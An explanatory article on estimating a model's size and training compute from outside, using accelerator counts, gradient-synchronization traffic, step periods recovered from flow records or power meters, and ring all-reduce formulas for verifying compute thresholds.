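# Estimating Model Size and Training Compute from Network Traffic and Step Timing

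## The estimation problem and the terms it needs

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Some laws and proposed treaties attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and the developer usually reports the figure. Outsiders who want to check it have less information. A cloud provider, for example, normally cannot see a customer's code or data, but it can count the accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs) assigned to a job, time the job, and log how many bytes the accelerators exchange and how often the pattern of exchanges repeats.

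Chip-hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours of use, set an upper limit on total compute. The traffic in which accelerators pool their corrections to the model indicates the model's size. Neither shows how much text the model was trained on. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists two models of 8 billion parameters each. DatologyAI 8B trained on 1 trillion tokens (word fragments) and took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, while Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion and took about 1.7 × 10²⁴. An observer who measured only the size of these models could not tell which one had used 36 times the compute.

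### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose count is N. Training feeds the model text, split into tokens of about four English characters each, and adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. It does this in steps that all follow the same sequence.

A training step starts with the forward pass, in which tokens go in at the first layer and predictions come out at the last. The loss measures the error in those predictions compared with the real text. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is a number for how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Since each parameter has one gradient, the full set of gradients is as large as the model. If several copies of the model have been working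 on different text, they then combine their gradients, which is called gradient synchronization. Finally, each copy updates its parameters. The time from one update to the next is the step period, T.

A batch is the set of tokens that the model processes between two updates. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026), a tutorial on how training produces network traffic, puts typical batches at one to ten million tokens. An accelerator can rarely fit its whole share of the batch in memory, so it processes the share in smaller portions, called micro-batches, and adds up their gradients until the last one is done.

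### Dividing the work among eight accelerators

The tutorial's running example is a small model patterned on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It has 128 million parameters in 12 layers and trains on batches of 524,288 tokens. Each number sent takes two bytes. A single accelerator would process each batch as 16 micro-batches of 32,768 tokens. With eight accelerators, there is a choice of what to split among them.

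Data parallelism splits the text among accelerators. Each holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes two of the 16 micro-batches. Once per step, after the micro-batches are done, an operation called AllReduce sums the gradients from the eight replicas and returns the total to each of them. Each replica's gradients take up 128 million × 2 bytes, or 256 MB. Doubling the batch size would not change this amount.

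Under pipeline parallelism, the eight accelerators together hold a single replica, with one or two layers on each. Each accelerator sends its intermediate results (activations) to the next, and the matching gradients return in the other direction. Avesani and colleagues calculate about 50 MB in each direction per micro-batch, or about 1.6 GB per step across each boundary between neighbors. Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens, so it carries information about the batch that gradient traffic lacks.

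Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across all eight accelerators, which work on the layer at the same time and combine partial results twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each exchange has a payload of about 50 MB, so the total over 12 layers and 16 micro-batches is roughly 39 GB per step. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one machine or a larger scale-up domain, a group of accelerators with very fast links of their own. Traffic on those links never reaches the data-center network, so a monitor on the network switches misses it.

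Large training runs mix these methods. For example, eight accelerators could hold two replicas of four accelerators each, with each replica split into two pipeline stages and each stage into two tensor-parallel halves. Each accelerator would then keep about a quarter of the parameters and synchronize about 64 MB of gradients with its counterpart in the other replica. An observer who saw the 64 MB and assumed that each accelerator held a full copy would estimate that the model has 32 million parameters. With sharded data parallelism, replicas divide up the stored parameters, gradients or optimizer state (the running averages that guide each update) and fetch what they need during the step, which adds a different kind of traffic. The number of bytes each accelerator sends also depends on how the software carries out the AllReduce, so 256 MB of gradients does not necessarily mean 256 MB of network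 traffic.

### Why training compute is about 6ND

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a simple rule that links compute to size and data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the rule in the form most of the field still uses.

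The factor of six comes from counting the arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter is multiplied by one input value and the product is added to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP.

*CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for code, explains in its derivation that the backward pass computes two gradients for each layer. The gradient for the layer's parameters is used to update them, and the gradient for its inputs is used to repeat the calculation in the layer before it. Computing each gradient takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, which adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Together with the 2 FLOP from the forward pass, this gives 6 FLOP per parameter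 per token. Updating the parameters requires little compute by comparison, since it happens once per batch and not once per token.

For the small model above, a step takes 6 × 128 million × 524,288, or about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training on 3 billion tokens would take about 5,700 steps and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all.

The rule omits some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. This arithmetic involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it was small in their models. For a transformer of standard proportions, its ratio to 6N is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). The ratio is 11% for the GPT-2-like example, which has a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 768. At a width of 16,384, it is about 4% with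 a context of 8,192 tokens but two thirds with a context of 131,072, where 6ND seriously undercounts the compute.

The rule also assumes that each token uses each parameter once. In T5, each token passes through only half of the parameters, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counted only the parameters active for a given token. Mixture-of-experts models need the same correction because they send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The rule underestimates compute for looped transformers, which run each token through the same block several times. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of such models, keeps the usual 2 and 4 FLOP but counts them for every pass through the block.

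Hardware often performs a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some measuring tools count that as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because manufacturers do so when they state a chip's peak speed. Mixing the conventions makes an estimate too high or too low by a factor of two.

### Who is watching, and what they see

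The cloud provider's access to data is the best documented. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and interviews with providers to sort the available data by level. Every provider has billing records, which show the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, and which are hard for the customer to falsify. The next level is power draw and network use between machines, which providers collect to keep the service running well. A customer could disguise these, but with some loss of performance. Some providers also record how busy each accelerator's cores and memory are. By design, providers do not see customers' code, data or training settings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives much the same list of what providers already collect and adds the layout of the network.

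A data-center operator who runs the switches can see finer detail. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Huawei Cloud that diagnoses slow training jobs from flow records and a map of which accelerators sit in which machine. A flow record logs the sender, receiver, start time, duration, number of bytes and switches on the path, but not the content. The operator knows which machines each tenant rents, but has to infer how many jobs run on them and how each job divides its work. It can tell jobs apart because accelerators exchange data only with others in the same job. Flow sizes show how a job divides its work, because within a step, pipeline transfers between two accelerators are all the same size, while data-parallel traffic usually comes in several sizes. The system was for maintenance, not regulation, and the customers had no reason to hide anything.

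Auditors and inspectors come from outside the operator. The auditor described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) works mostly from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, all of which the provider supplies. A treaty inspector may face a state that wants to conceal a training run, and so cannot simply trust the operator's logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers security features inside the chips, taps on the links between them, and analog sensors such as power meters. It adds that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested.

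An inspector with only a power meter could learn the step period of a training run, but not how many bytes the network carries, so the meter would give no direct information about the model's size. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes large power swings within each step as the work shifts between computation and communication. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing such swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks these swings, about one per second, in simulated data from a single meter for a whole facility. Steps can take longer, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works with periods of one to ten seconds for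 large runs on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

### Knowns and unknowns

For an observer with both allocation records and network logs, the problem involves nine quantities. The last column gives their values for the GPT-2-like model under plain data parallelism. These values are based on the 105,000 tokens per second that Avesani and colleagues measured on one accelerator, and they exclude synchronization time.

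| Quantity | Visible from outside? | Eight-accelerator example |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, G | Yes | 8 |
| Running time, R | Yes | About 1 hour for 3 billion tokens |
| Bytes per step, V | Yes, where traffic crosses a monitored network | Follows from 256 MB of gradients |
| Step period, T | Yes | About 0.6 seconds |
| Parameter count, N | No | 128 million |
| Batch in tokens, B | No | 524,288 |
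| Number format | No | 2 bytes per gradient value |
| Parallel layout | No | 8 replicas, one accelerator each |
| Utilization, u | Sometimes, in part | Share of peak speed put to use |

Two routes lead from here to C. One counts the model's operations. The number of steps is R/T, so the number of tokens D is B × R/T, and the rule becomes:

C ≈ 6 × N × B × R/T

The other counts chip time. If F is the peak speed of one accelerator in FLOP per second, then:

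C ≈ G × F × u × R

Avellar and Grunewald give their auditor this second formula, with a default value for utilization when it hasn't been measured. Setting u to 1 makes the formula an upper bound. Heim and colleagues point out that this bound holds even when the provider doesn't know what the customer was running, because no single job can have used more than the customer's whole allocation.

Both formulas describe the same training run, and EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide for people who train models, writes them as one equation. For a single step it reads:

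6 × N × B ≈ G × F × u × T

The observer knows G and T, and can look up F given the type of chip and the number format. They can calculate N from gradient traffic if they have guessed the format and the layout correctly. Reading the 256 MB as four-byte numbers, for instance, would halve the estimate of N. B and u are still unknown, with only one equation relating them. Assuming a value for u gives a batch size, and from it a token count, but putting that token count back into 6ND only reproduces the original chip-time estimate. Traffic provides an independent check on compute only when the batch size can be determined another way, most likely from pipeline traffic.

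## Finding the job, its size and its step period from outside

Network records give an observer a log of flows from many jobs, mixed together and without job names. LLMPrism, the Huawei Cloud system that Jiang and colleagues describe, recovers the jobs, their layout and their timing from such a log.

### Sorting flows into jobs

LLMPrism starts with the pairs of accelerators that exchange data. It follows these links from one accelerator to the next and groups all the accelerators they connect.

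The groups are usually smaller than the job. Suppose a job uses four machines, A to D, with eight accelerators each. Machines A and B hold the two pipeline stages of one replica, and C and D hold those of another. The eight accelerators in each machine split every layer by tensor parallelism. Accelerator 1 in machine A sends activations to accelerator 1 in B and synchronizes gradients with accelerator 1 in C. It exchanges far more data with the other seven accelerators in A, but that traffic uses internal links and doesn't pass through the network switches. Grouping accelerators by the traffic visible at the switches therefore gives eight groups of four, one for each position in a machine.

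LLMPrism then merges groups that share machines. All eight groups in the example are in machines A to D, so they become one job with 32 accelerators.

This merge could go wrong if two jobs shared a machine, but most jobs probably don't. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a network monitoring system at Alibaba Cloud, where customers train models in containers (isolated software environments that can share a machine). About 83% of the containers had eight network cards, normally one per accelerator, and eight accelerators fill a typical training machine. Another 9% had four cards, so two of those containers could share a machine.

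Jobs that run on a single machine produce no training traffic on the network, so an observer who relied on the network would miss them. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs that a single project used to adapt language models to medical text. Single-machine jobs were 76.9% of all jobs but took only 1.8% of the GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more machines were 3.3% of the total and took 73.3% of the time. On a cluster like this one, the observer would miss most of the jobs but very little of the compute.

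In the same records, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time, because the team set a high maximum number of steps and stopped each run when it had converged or was no longer useful. An auditor working from job logs who counted only jobs marked as completed would have missed most of the computation.

### Step boundaries and parallel layout

Once LLMPrism has identified the job, it analyzes the flows between each pair of accelerators over time. Gradient synchronization causes a burst of traffic near the end of each step, and traffic then drops while the replicas work on the next batch. The system finds the boundaries between steps with change-point detection, a statistical method for locating when the behavior of a series changes. The time from one boundary to the next is the step period.

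Within each step, the system counts the different flow sizes a pair exchanges. It labels a pair with one size as pipeline-parallel, since every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, and a pair with several as data-parallel. The training software usually sends gradients in several chunks as the backward pass produces them, and the chunks differ in size because the layers do.

A gap in the log can make a data-parallel pair look like a pipeline pair. LLMPrism corrects such errors by transitivity. If accelerator 1 synchronizes gradients with accelerator 2, and 2 with 3, then all three hold the same part of the model in different replicas. Any traffic between 1 and 3 must also be data-parallel, even if LLMPrism first labeled it as pipeline traffic based on the size count.

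The labels give the number of replicas and pipeline stages. The observer can't see the degree of tensor parallelism, but can often calculate it by dividing the number of accelerators by the number of replicas and then by the number of stages. In the example, 32 accelerators, two replicas and two stages give a degree of eight. This figure is less certain than the other two because other ways of sharing work inside a machine would also give eight.

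Jiang and colleagues tested each stage separately. The system found all 19 jobs running on 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled 96% of the pairs correctly from one minute of data, and all of them after the transitivity repair. The reconstructed timelines were within 0.3% of the true ones.

An error of 0.3% in the step period changes the estimated number of steps by about 0.3%, which is far smaller than the factor-of-two error from guessing the wrong number format. One minute of data may not always be enough, because it covers 60 steps in a job that updates once a second but only two in a job with 30-second steps.

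LLMPrism does not estimate model size, because diagnosing slow jobs requires only the layout and the timing. Converting bytes to parameters requires a separate formula with its own assumptions. The tests are also somewhat favorable, because the true layouts came from tenants inside the company, and outside customers may use more unusual ones.

### What coarser records lose

LLMPrism uses records of individual flows, which not every operator has. Alibaba Cloud, for example, can't modify the networking software inside customers' containers to log each connection. Liu and colleagues use only the throughput of each network card, averaged over one second, with no information about which machine is sending to which.

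Their method relies on the replicas doing the same work at the same time. Accelerators that hold the same part of the model in different replicas therefore have nearly identical cycles of high and low traffic. The method turns each accelerator's throughput into a frequency spectrum and groups accelerators with similar spectra. The groups should be as equal in size as possible, the group size must divide the total number of accelerators, and no group may contain two accelerators from the same machine. The number of accelerators in a group is then the number of replicas, and dividing the total by it gives the number of accelerators per replica. The order in which the traffic bursts start shows which pipeline stage comes first.

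Liu and colleagues give the example of a job on 512 GPUs, split eight ways by each of the three methods. It should produce 64 groups of eight GPUs. Each GPU has 64 possible partners but exchanges data with only nine of them, which is consistent with seven counterparts in the other replicas and two pipeline neighbors.

The system used these layouts to decide which network paths to test for faults, and it found 4,816 failures in six months with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall. These percentages measure fault detection, not how often the system got the layout right. A wrong layout would lower them only if it led the system to skip a path that then failed.

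One-second averages are enough to show the training cycle at Alibaba because a typical step there takes about 30 seconds. But averaging lowers the recorded peaks to about 15 gigabits per second, when the true peaks are close to the full speed of the link. An observer needs at least two readings per cycle to detect it, so with one-second readings, any job with steps shorter than two seconds would show no recognizable cycle, or one with the wrong period.

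Some monitoring systems sample traffic, recording only a fraction of packets and scaling up the result. Suppose a log keeps one packet in 4,096, and two accelerators exchange 64 MB of gradients in packets of 4,096 bytes. The log would contain about four of the roughly 15,600 packets, so the estimated size would have a random error of around 50%. Over 1,000 steps it would contain about 3,800 packets, and the error in the average would fall below 2%. Sampling therefore preserves the average bytes per step fairly well but loses the sizes of individual flows, which LLMPrism needs to tell pipeline from data-parallel traffic. Liu and colleagues decided against sampling because it can miss some paths altogether.

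How often the log starts a new record also matters. Training software tends to keep its connections open for the whole job, so a log with one entry per connection would show the total bytes and the running time but not the individual steps.

Konishi and colleagues read the byte counters on the network cards about every 60 seconds and took the difference, which gives only the average rate over each minute. In a job on 64 machines, each of the eight ports on the busiest machine peaked at about 22.6 GB per second, counting both directions. The nominal capacity of a port is 100 GB per second. A port running steadily at about a quarter of its capacity would produce the same reading as one running at full capacity for about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that their figures may therefore understate the peaks.

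This averaging preserves the total number of bytes, so an observer who learned the step period from another source could multiply it by the average rate to get the bytes per step. At 22.6 GB per second, a five-second step would mean 113 GB per port and a ten-second step 226 GB. But this total would include every kind of traffic. When Konishi and colleagues profiled a benchmark run of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 256 GPUs, pipeline transfers took 91% of the communication time on the GPU they examined, and gradient synchronization between replicas took less than 4%. These are shares of time, which can include waiting, rather than shares of bytes, but they suggest that treating a port's total as gradient traffic would be a mistake.

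Relying on a single port to represent the whole job is risky too. In a second job, on 32 machines, six ports on the busiest machine carried about 18.9 GB per second each and the other two about 8. The estimate would differ by more than a factor of two depending on which port was chosen.

Counters on the switches were even less useful, because they add up the traffic of a whole pod, a group of machines connected to the same set of switches. When the busiest machine in the 64-machine job was moving about 181 GB per second, the switches in one pod recorded only 45.2 GB per second. The job spanned two pods, and Konishi and colleagues had counters for only one of them. During the 32-machine job, the pod's total swung between 254 and 627 GB per second within a few seconds, and part of this came from a six-machine job in the same pod. Konishi and colleagues conclude that pod totals cannot be attributed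 to individual jobs.

### The step period from power draw

An observer can also measure the step period from power draw, without network logs. All the accelerators in a job pause together to combine gradients, so their total power draw falls and rises once per step. A step period of T seconds appears as a frequency of 1/T hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

Little public data exists on these cycles. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled the load to study its effect on the grid, and they note that measurements from next-generation data centers are not public. They assume a frequency of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, based on reports that linked AI data centers to grid disturbances near 1 Hz. In their model, power falls by about 30% during synchronization, and computation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*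 reports measurements from a large job on H100s, where most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

Other evidence points to longer steps. The GPT-3 benchmark on the Japanese cluster used batches of 1,024 sequences, or 2.1 million tokens at GPT-3's standard length of 2,048 tokens per sequence. The 256 GPUs processed about 708 tokens per second each, so a step must have taken between 11 and 12 seconds. The same calculation gives 8 to 9 seconds for the runs on 512 and 768 GPUs.

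| Source | Step period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | 0.7–2 seconds | Modeling assumption |
| *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* | 1–10 seconds | Representative values for H100 training |
| *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* | About 1 second to tens of seconds | Production experience, depending on job size |
| Konishi and colleagues | 8–12 seconds | Calculated from benchmark throughput |
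| Liu and colleagues | About 30 seconds | Typical step at Alibaba Cloud |

With a range this wide, an observer has to measure each job's step period rather than assume a typical value. The range also affects the choice of instrument. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data searches for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which corresponds to steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Most steps in the lower half of the table are too long for it, although Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could search lower frequencies by analyzing longer stretches of data.

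The step period of a real job drifts as hardware heats up or a slow machine delays the others, so the detector follows the cycle as its frequency changes. Within its range, it needed five minutes of data to find all the simulated training runs when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was extreme, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, the detection rate fell to 32%.

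The meters already in data centers can be slower than this. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe the power monitoring at a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. Such logs would miss a one-second cycle but could show a 30-second one. The engineers also attached an oscilloscope to a rack. An oscilloscope is fast enough for any step period, but they considered it too intrusive to use across the site.

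Detecting training is also easier than measuring its period. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether their detector picked up a run, but not how accurately it estimated the step time. Their frequency bins are 0.0625 Hz wide, which at 0.9 Hz allows an error of 3% to 4% in either direction. An observer who already knew a run was in progress could measure the period more accurately by counting cycles over a longer time.

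Larger errors come from picking the wrong frequency. At two readings per second, a cycle of 1.3 Hz looks exactly like one of 0.7 Hz. The simulated detector still registers the run, but anyone reading off the period would get 1.4 seconds instead of 0.8. Hardware can also produce its own cycles. Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in measurements on a single A100 GPU and traced it to the card's power management.

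The step frequency can also be misidentified because power switches abruptly between high and low, and a wave of this shape contains multiples of its basic frequency. If computation takes up a fraction d of each step, the strength of the nth multiple is proportional to |sin(πnd)|/n. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses d = 0.8, which makes the component at twice the basic frequency about 80% as strong as the basic one. An observer who mistook it for the step frequency would estimate half the true step period and twice the true number of steps. For a ten-second step, the basic frequency of 0.1 Hz lies outside the range that Kimpson and colleagues search, but its third multiple, 0.3 Hz, is right at the edge.

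A meter for a whole facility also measures the combined power of all the jobs running there. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) studies several jobs with cycles near 1 Hz. The standard deviation of their total power was 0.93 megawatts when the cycles were closely aligned, 0.55 with random start times, and 0.49 with start times chosen to make the cycles cancel out. Each job's own power profile stayed the same, so a meter on the racks of a single job would still have recorded the full cycle.

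Operators have good reason to go further and smooth each job's load, since large power swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid. They can do this in several ways, which differ in how much of the cycle a meter can still detect. For example, NVIDIA's GB200 has a setting that keeps a chip's power above a chosen floor. According to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, the floor can't exceed 90% of the chip's rated power, while short peaks reach at least 110%. A much shallower cycle with the same period can therefore remain.

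Batteries and capacitors can hide more. *EasyRider* proposes rack-level hardware that spreads abrupt changes in load over 30 seconds or more, so a meter on the grid side would register only a slow change. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the storage and the accelerators, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the steps.

The third option is to keep the chips busy during the pauses. Ardestani and colleagues run dummy calculations alongside training, which back off when the real work needs the hardware. The training pulses disappeared at the scale of the whole cluster, and performance fell by less than 3%. Moving the meter closer would help less here, because the accelerators themselves draw a steadier load. But the replicas still have to combine their gradients before every update, so an operator with detailed enough network records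 could still find the step period in the traffic.

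## From gradient traffic to parameter count

An observer who knows how many replicas a job has and when each step begins and ends can estimate the parameter count from the gradient traffic in a single step. The relation between traffic and parameter count depends on how the software combines the gradients.

### Ring all-reduce

Suppose 16 accelerators each hold a full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each accelerator finishes its backward pass with 16 GB of gradients. The simplest way to combine them would be for every accelerator to send its 16 GB to the other 15, a total of 240 GB per accelerator per step. This method is so wasteful that Avesani and colleagues describe it only as a baseline.

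A ring all-reduce gets the same result with an eighth of the traffic. The software arranges the accelerators in a ring, where each one sends only to the next, and divides the gradients into 16 chunks of 1 GB. The exchange then has two phases:

1. Reduce-scatter: in each round, every accelerator sends one chunk to the next accelerator and receives a different chunk from the one before it. It adds the incoming chunk to its own gradients for the same parameters and passes on the sum in the next round. After 15 rounds, each accelerator holds one chunk with the total from all 16.
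2. All-gather: the finished chunks travel around the ring for another 15 rounds, until every accelerator has all of them.

Each accelerator sends 1 GB in each of the 30 rounds, so it sends 30 GB per step and receives the same amount.

In general, with d replicas, P parameters on each accelerator and b bytes per value, a chunk is P × b/d bytes and there are 2(d − 1) rounds. The number of bytes each accelerator sends per step is therefore:

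V = 2(d − 1)/d × P × b

The factor 2(d − 1)/d equals 1 for two replicas, 1.5 for four and 1.875 for 16. It approaches 2 as the number of replicas grows.

Some software uses a tree instead of a ring. Accelerators sum the gradients as they pass them up the branches, then send the total back down. Avesani and colleagues show that the average number of bytes per accelerator is the same as in a ring. But an accelerator at the end of a branch sends its gradients only once, while one in the middle sends data both up and down. In a large job, an observer who measured only the end of a branch would get about half the ring figure, so averaging over all the accelerators is safer. Rings are more common for payloads as large as a model's gradients, because the links near the root of a tree can become a bottleneck.

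### From bytes back to parameters

The observer wants N, the size of the whole model, and the formula contains P, the share on one accelerator. Each replica occupies G/d accelerators. If the software spreads the model evenly over them, then P = Nd/G, and the formula becomes:

V = 2(d − 1) × N × b / G

Solving for N gives:

N = V × G / (2(d − 1) × b)

In the example, V is 30 GB, G and d are both 16, and b is 2. The formula gives 30 × 16 / (2 × 15 × 2), or 8 billion parameters.

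Now suppose the same 16 accelerators train the model as four replicas of four accelerators each. Each accelerator holds 2 billion parameters and sends 1.5 × 2 × 2, or 6 GB, per step. The formula gives 6 × 16 / (2 × 3 × 2), or 8 billion parameters again. The result is the same whether the four accelerators in a replica divide the model by tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism or both, because the formula uses the number of replicas and not how each one is divided.

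*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 39-billion-parameter model in two such layouts, both with 64 GPUs and four replicas. One had four pipeline stages and four-way tensor parallelism, and the other two stages and eight-way tensor parallelism. With two-byte gradients, the formula gives 7.3 GB per accelerator for both.

The observer needs the right number of replicas, which Jiang and colleagues recover from flow records. Someone who saw 6 GB per accelerator and assumed 16 replicas would estimate 1.6 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Miscounting by one matters most in small jobs. Counting two replicas when there are three doubles the estimate, while counting 100 when there are 101 changes it by 1%.

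Real models are rarely spread quite evenly across accelerators. The first and last pipeline stages also hold the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so engineers often give them fewer layers. The observer can avoid most of this problem by replacing V × G in the formula with the total gradient traffic of all the accelerators, so the shares no longer need to be equal.

A more serious problem is that V counts every byte an accelerator sends, including bytes on internal links. Suppose the 16 accelerators with full copies are in two machines of eight. The ring enters and leaves each machine once, so seven of the eight accelerators in a machine send to a neighbor in the same machine. Each accelerator sends 30 GB per step, but only 30 GB in total leaves each machine, not 240 GB. An observer who divided that 30 GB by eight would get 3.75 GB per accelerator and estimate 1 billion parameters.

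This error disappears when each replica fills one or more whole machines, because an accelerator's counterparts are then all in other machines. For example, Li and colleagues observed more gradient traffic between machines when the 39-billion-parameter model used eight-way tensor parallelism, which fills a machine of eight GPUs, than when it used four-way.

### A test on captured packets

*Distributed AI fabrics*, Camilli's master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, compares the ring formula with recorded network packets. Camilli trained DistilGPT2, a small language model with 81,912,576 parameters, using plain data parallelism on one server. Separate software containers acted as the machines of a cluster and exchanged data over a virtual network. The training code sent a marker packet at the start and end of each synchronization, so Camilli could count the bytes for each step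 exactly.

| Set-up | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 replicas, 4 bytes per gradient | 327.7 MB | 328.1 MB |
| 4 replicas, 4 bytes per gradient | 491.5 MB | 492.1 MB |
| 2 replicas, 8 bytes per gradient | 655.3 MB | 656.3 MB |

The figures are the bytes each replica sends in one step. All three measurements are within 0.2% of the formula. Working backward from 328.1 MB gives 82.0 million parameters, and the true count is 81.9 million.

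As expected, doubling the batch size left the bytes per step unchanged, while doubling the size of each number doubled them. An observer who assumed four-byte gradients in the eight-byte run would have estimated 164 million parameters.

Camilli then limited one link in the four-replica ring to 50 megabits per second. The typical synchronization took 88 seconds instead of 20, but the number of bytes changed by less than 0.5%. Byte counts are therefore better for estimating model size than burst length, which also depends on network speed.

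An observer should leave out the traffic at the start of a job. In the two-replica run, one side sent 491.5 MB more than the other, which Camilli attributes to copying the initial model to the other replica. The extra traffic raised that side's total by 6% because the run lasted only 25 steps, and it would hardly matter over many thousands.

These were close to ideal conditions. All the traffic crossed the monitored network, there was no tensor or pipeline traffic to remove, and marker packets showed the step boundaries, which an outsider would have to infer. Large clusters also use different network protocols, which let network cards read and write accelerator memory directly. Avesani and colleagues expect these protocols to add a few percent to the payload under favorable conditions, and possibly more when congestion forces the network to resend data.

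### Bytes moved per parameter

In plain data parallelism, the factor 2b in the formula stands for two transfers of b bytes for each parameter: one in the reduce-scatter and one in the all-gather. Sharded data parallelism uses the same two operations in different combinations. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* gives the cost of a ring reduce-scatter as (n − 1)/n times the size of the data, where n is the number of accelerators, and an all-gather costs the same. The formula therefore still works if k, the total bytes moved per parameter, replaces 2b:

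N = V × G / ((d − 1) × k)

Here d is the number of accelerators that share the same part of the model, though perhaps none of them permanently stores all of it.

*ZeRO* (2019), which introduced this family of methods, counts the transfers for each version. If the replicas divide up only the gradients and optimizer state, a reduce-scatter gives each accelerator the summed gradients for its portion of the parameters. Each accelerator updates its portion, and an all-gather sends the updated parameters to the others. This makes two transfers per parameter, as in plain data parallelism.

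If the replicas also split the parameters among themselves, each accelerator fetches the ones it lacks for the forward pass, discards them after use, and fetches them again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then combines the gradients. These three transfers produce 1.5 times the traffic of plain data parallelism when parameters and gradients are sent at the same precision.

Parameters and gradients can also use different numbers of bytes per value. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* documentation covers three combinations: two bytes for both, four bytes for both, and two-byte parameters with four-byte gradients. A single line in a settings file can determine the choice. For example, AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference* lists an option to combine gradients in a 16-bit format, which saves bandwidth and is off by default.

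The table below shows common cases, with transfers in the order they happen. The last column gives the model size an observer would infer from 30 GB per accelerator per step on 16 accelerators with no tensor or pipeline parallelism.

| Set-up | Transfers per parameter (bytes) | k | Inferred N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism, 2-byte gradients | 2 + 2 | 4 | 8.0 billion |
| Sharded gradients and optimizer state, 2-byte numbers | 2 + 2 | 4 | 8.0 billion |
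| Sharded gradients and optimizer state, 4-byte gradients, 2-byte parameters | 4 + 2 | 6 | 5.3 billion |
| Sharded parameters as well, 2-byte numbers | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 | 5.3 billion |
| Plain data parallelism, 4-byte gradients | 4 + 4 | 8 | 4.0 billion |
| Sharded parameters as well, 4-byte gradients, 2-byte parameters | 2 + 2 + 4 | 8 | 4.0 billion |

Every row is consistent with the same 30 GB total, so an observer who knows only the total can't determine whether k is 4, 6 or 8, and the largest estimate of N is twice the smallest. The observer doesn't need to distinguish set-ups with the same k, since they lead to the same N.

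The timing of the traffic can rule out some rows. Fetching sharded parameters causes traffic during the forward pass, when plain data parallelism has no gradients to send. With four-byte gradients and two-byte parameters, the reduce-scatter carries twice as many bytes as the all-gather that follows the update.

Gradient traffic depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per value, so an observer cannot use any pattern in it to tell a model with 8 billion parameters in two-byte numbers from one with 4 billion in four-byte numbers. The observer has to get the number format from another source, such as the customer's declaration or common practice for that type of chip.

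The true k can also lie well outside the range in the table. The count of three transfers for sharded parameters holds only if each accelerator runs the forward and backward passes once per update. If an accelerator instead processes four micro-batches per update and discards the fetched parameters after each pass, it fetches them eight times. With two-byte numbers, that is 16 bytes for parameters and at least 2 for gradients, so k would be at least 18. An observer who used k = 6 would overestimate the model's size by a factor of three or more.

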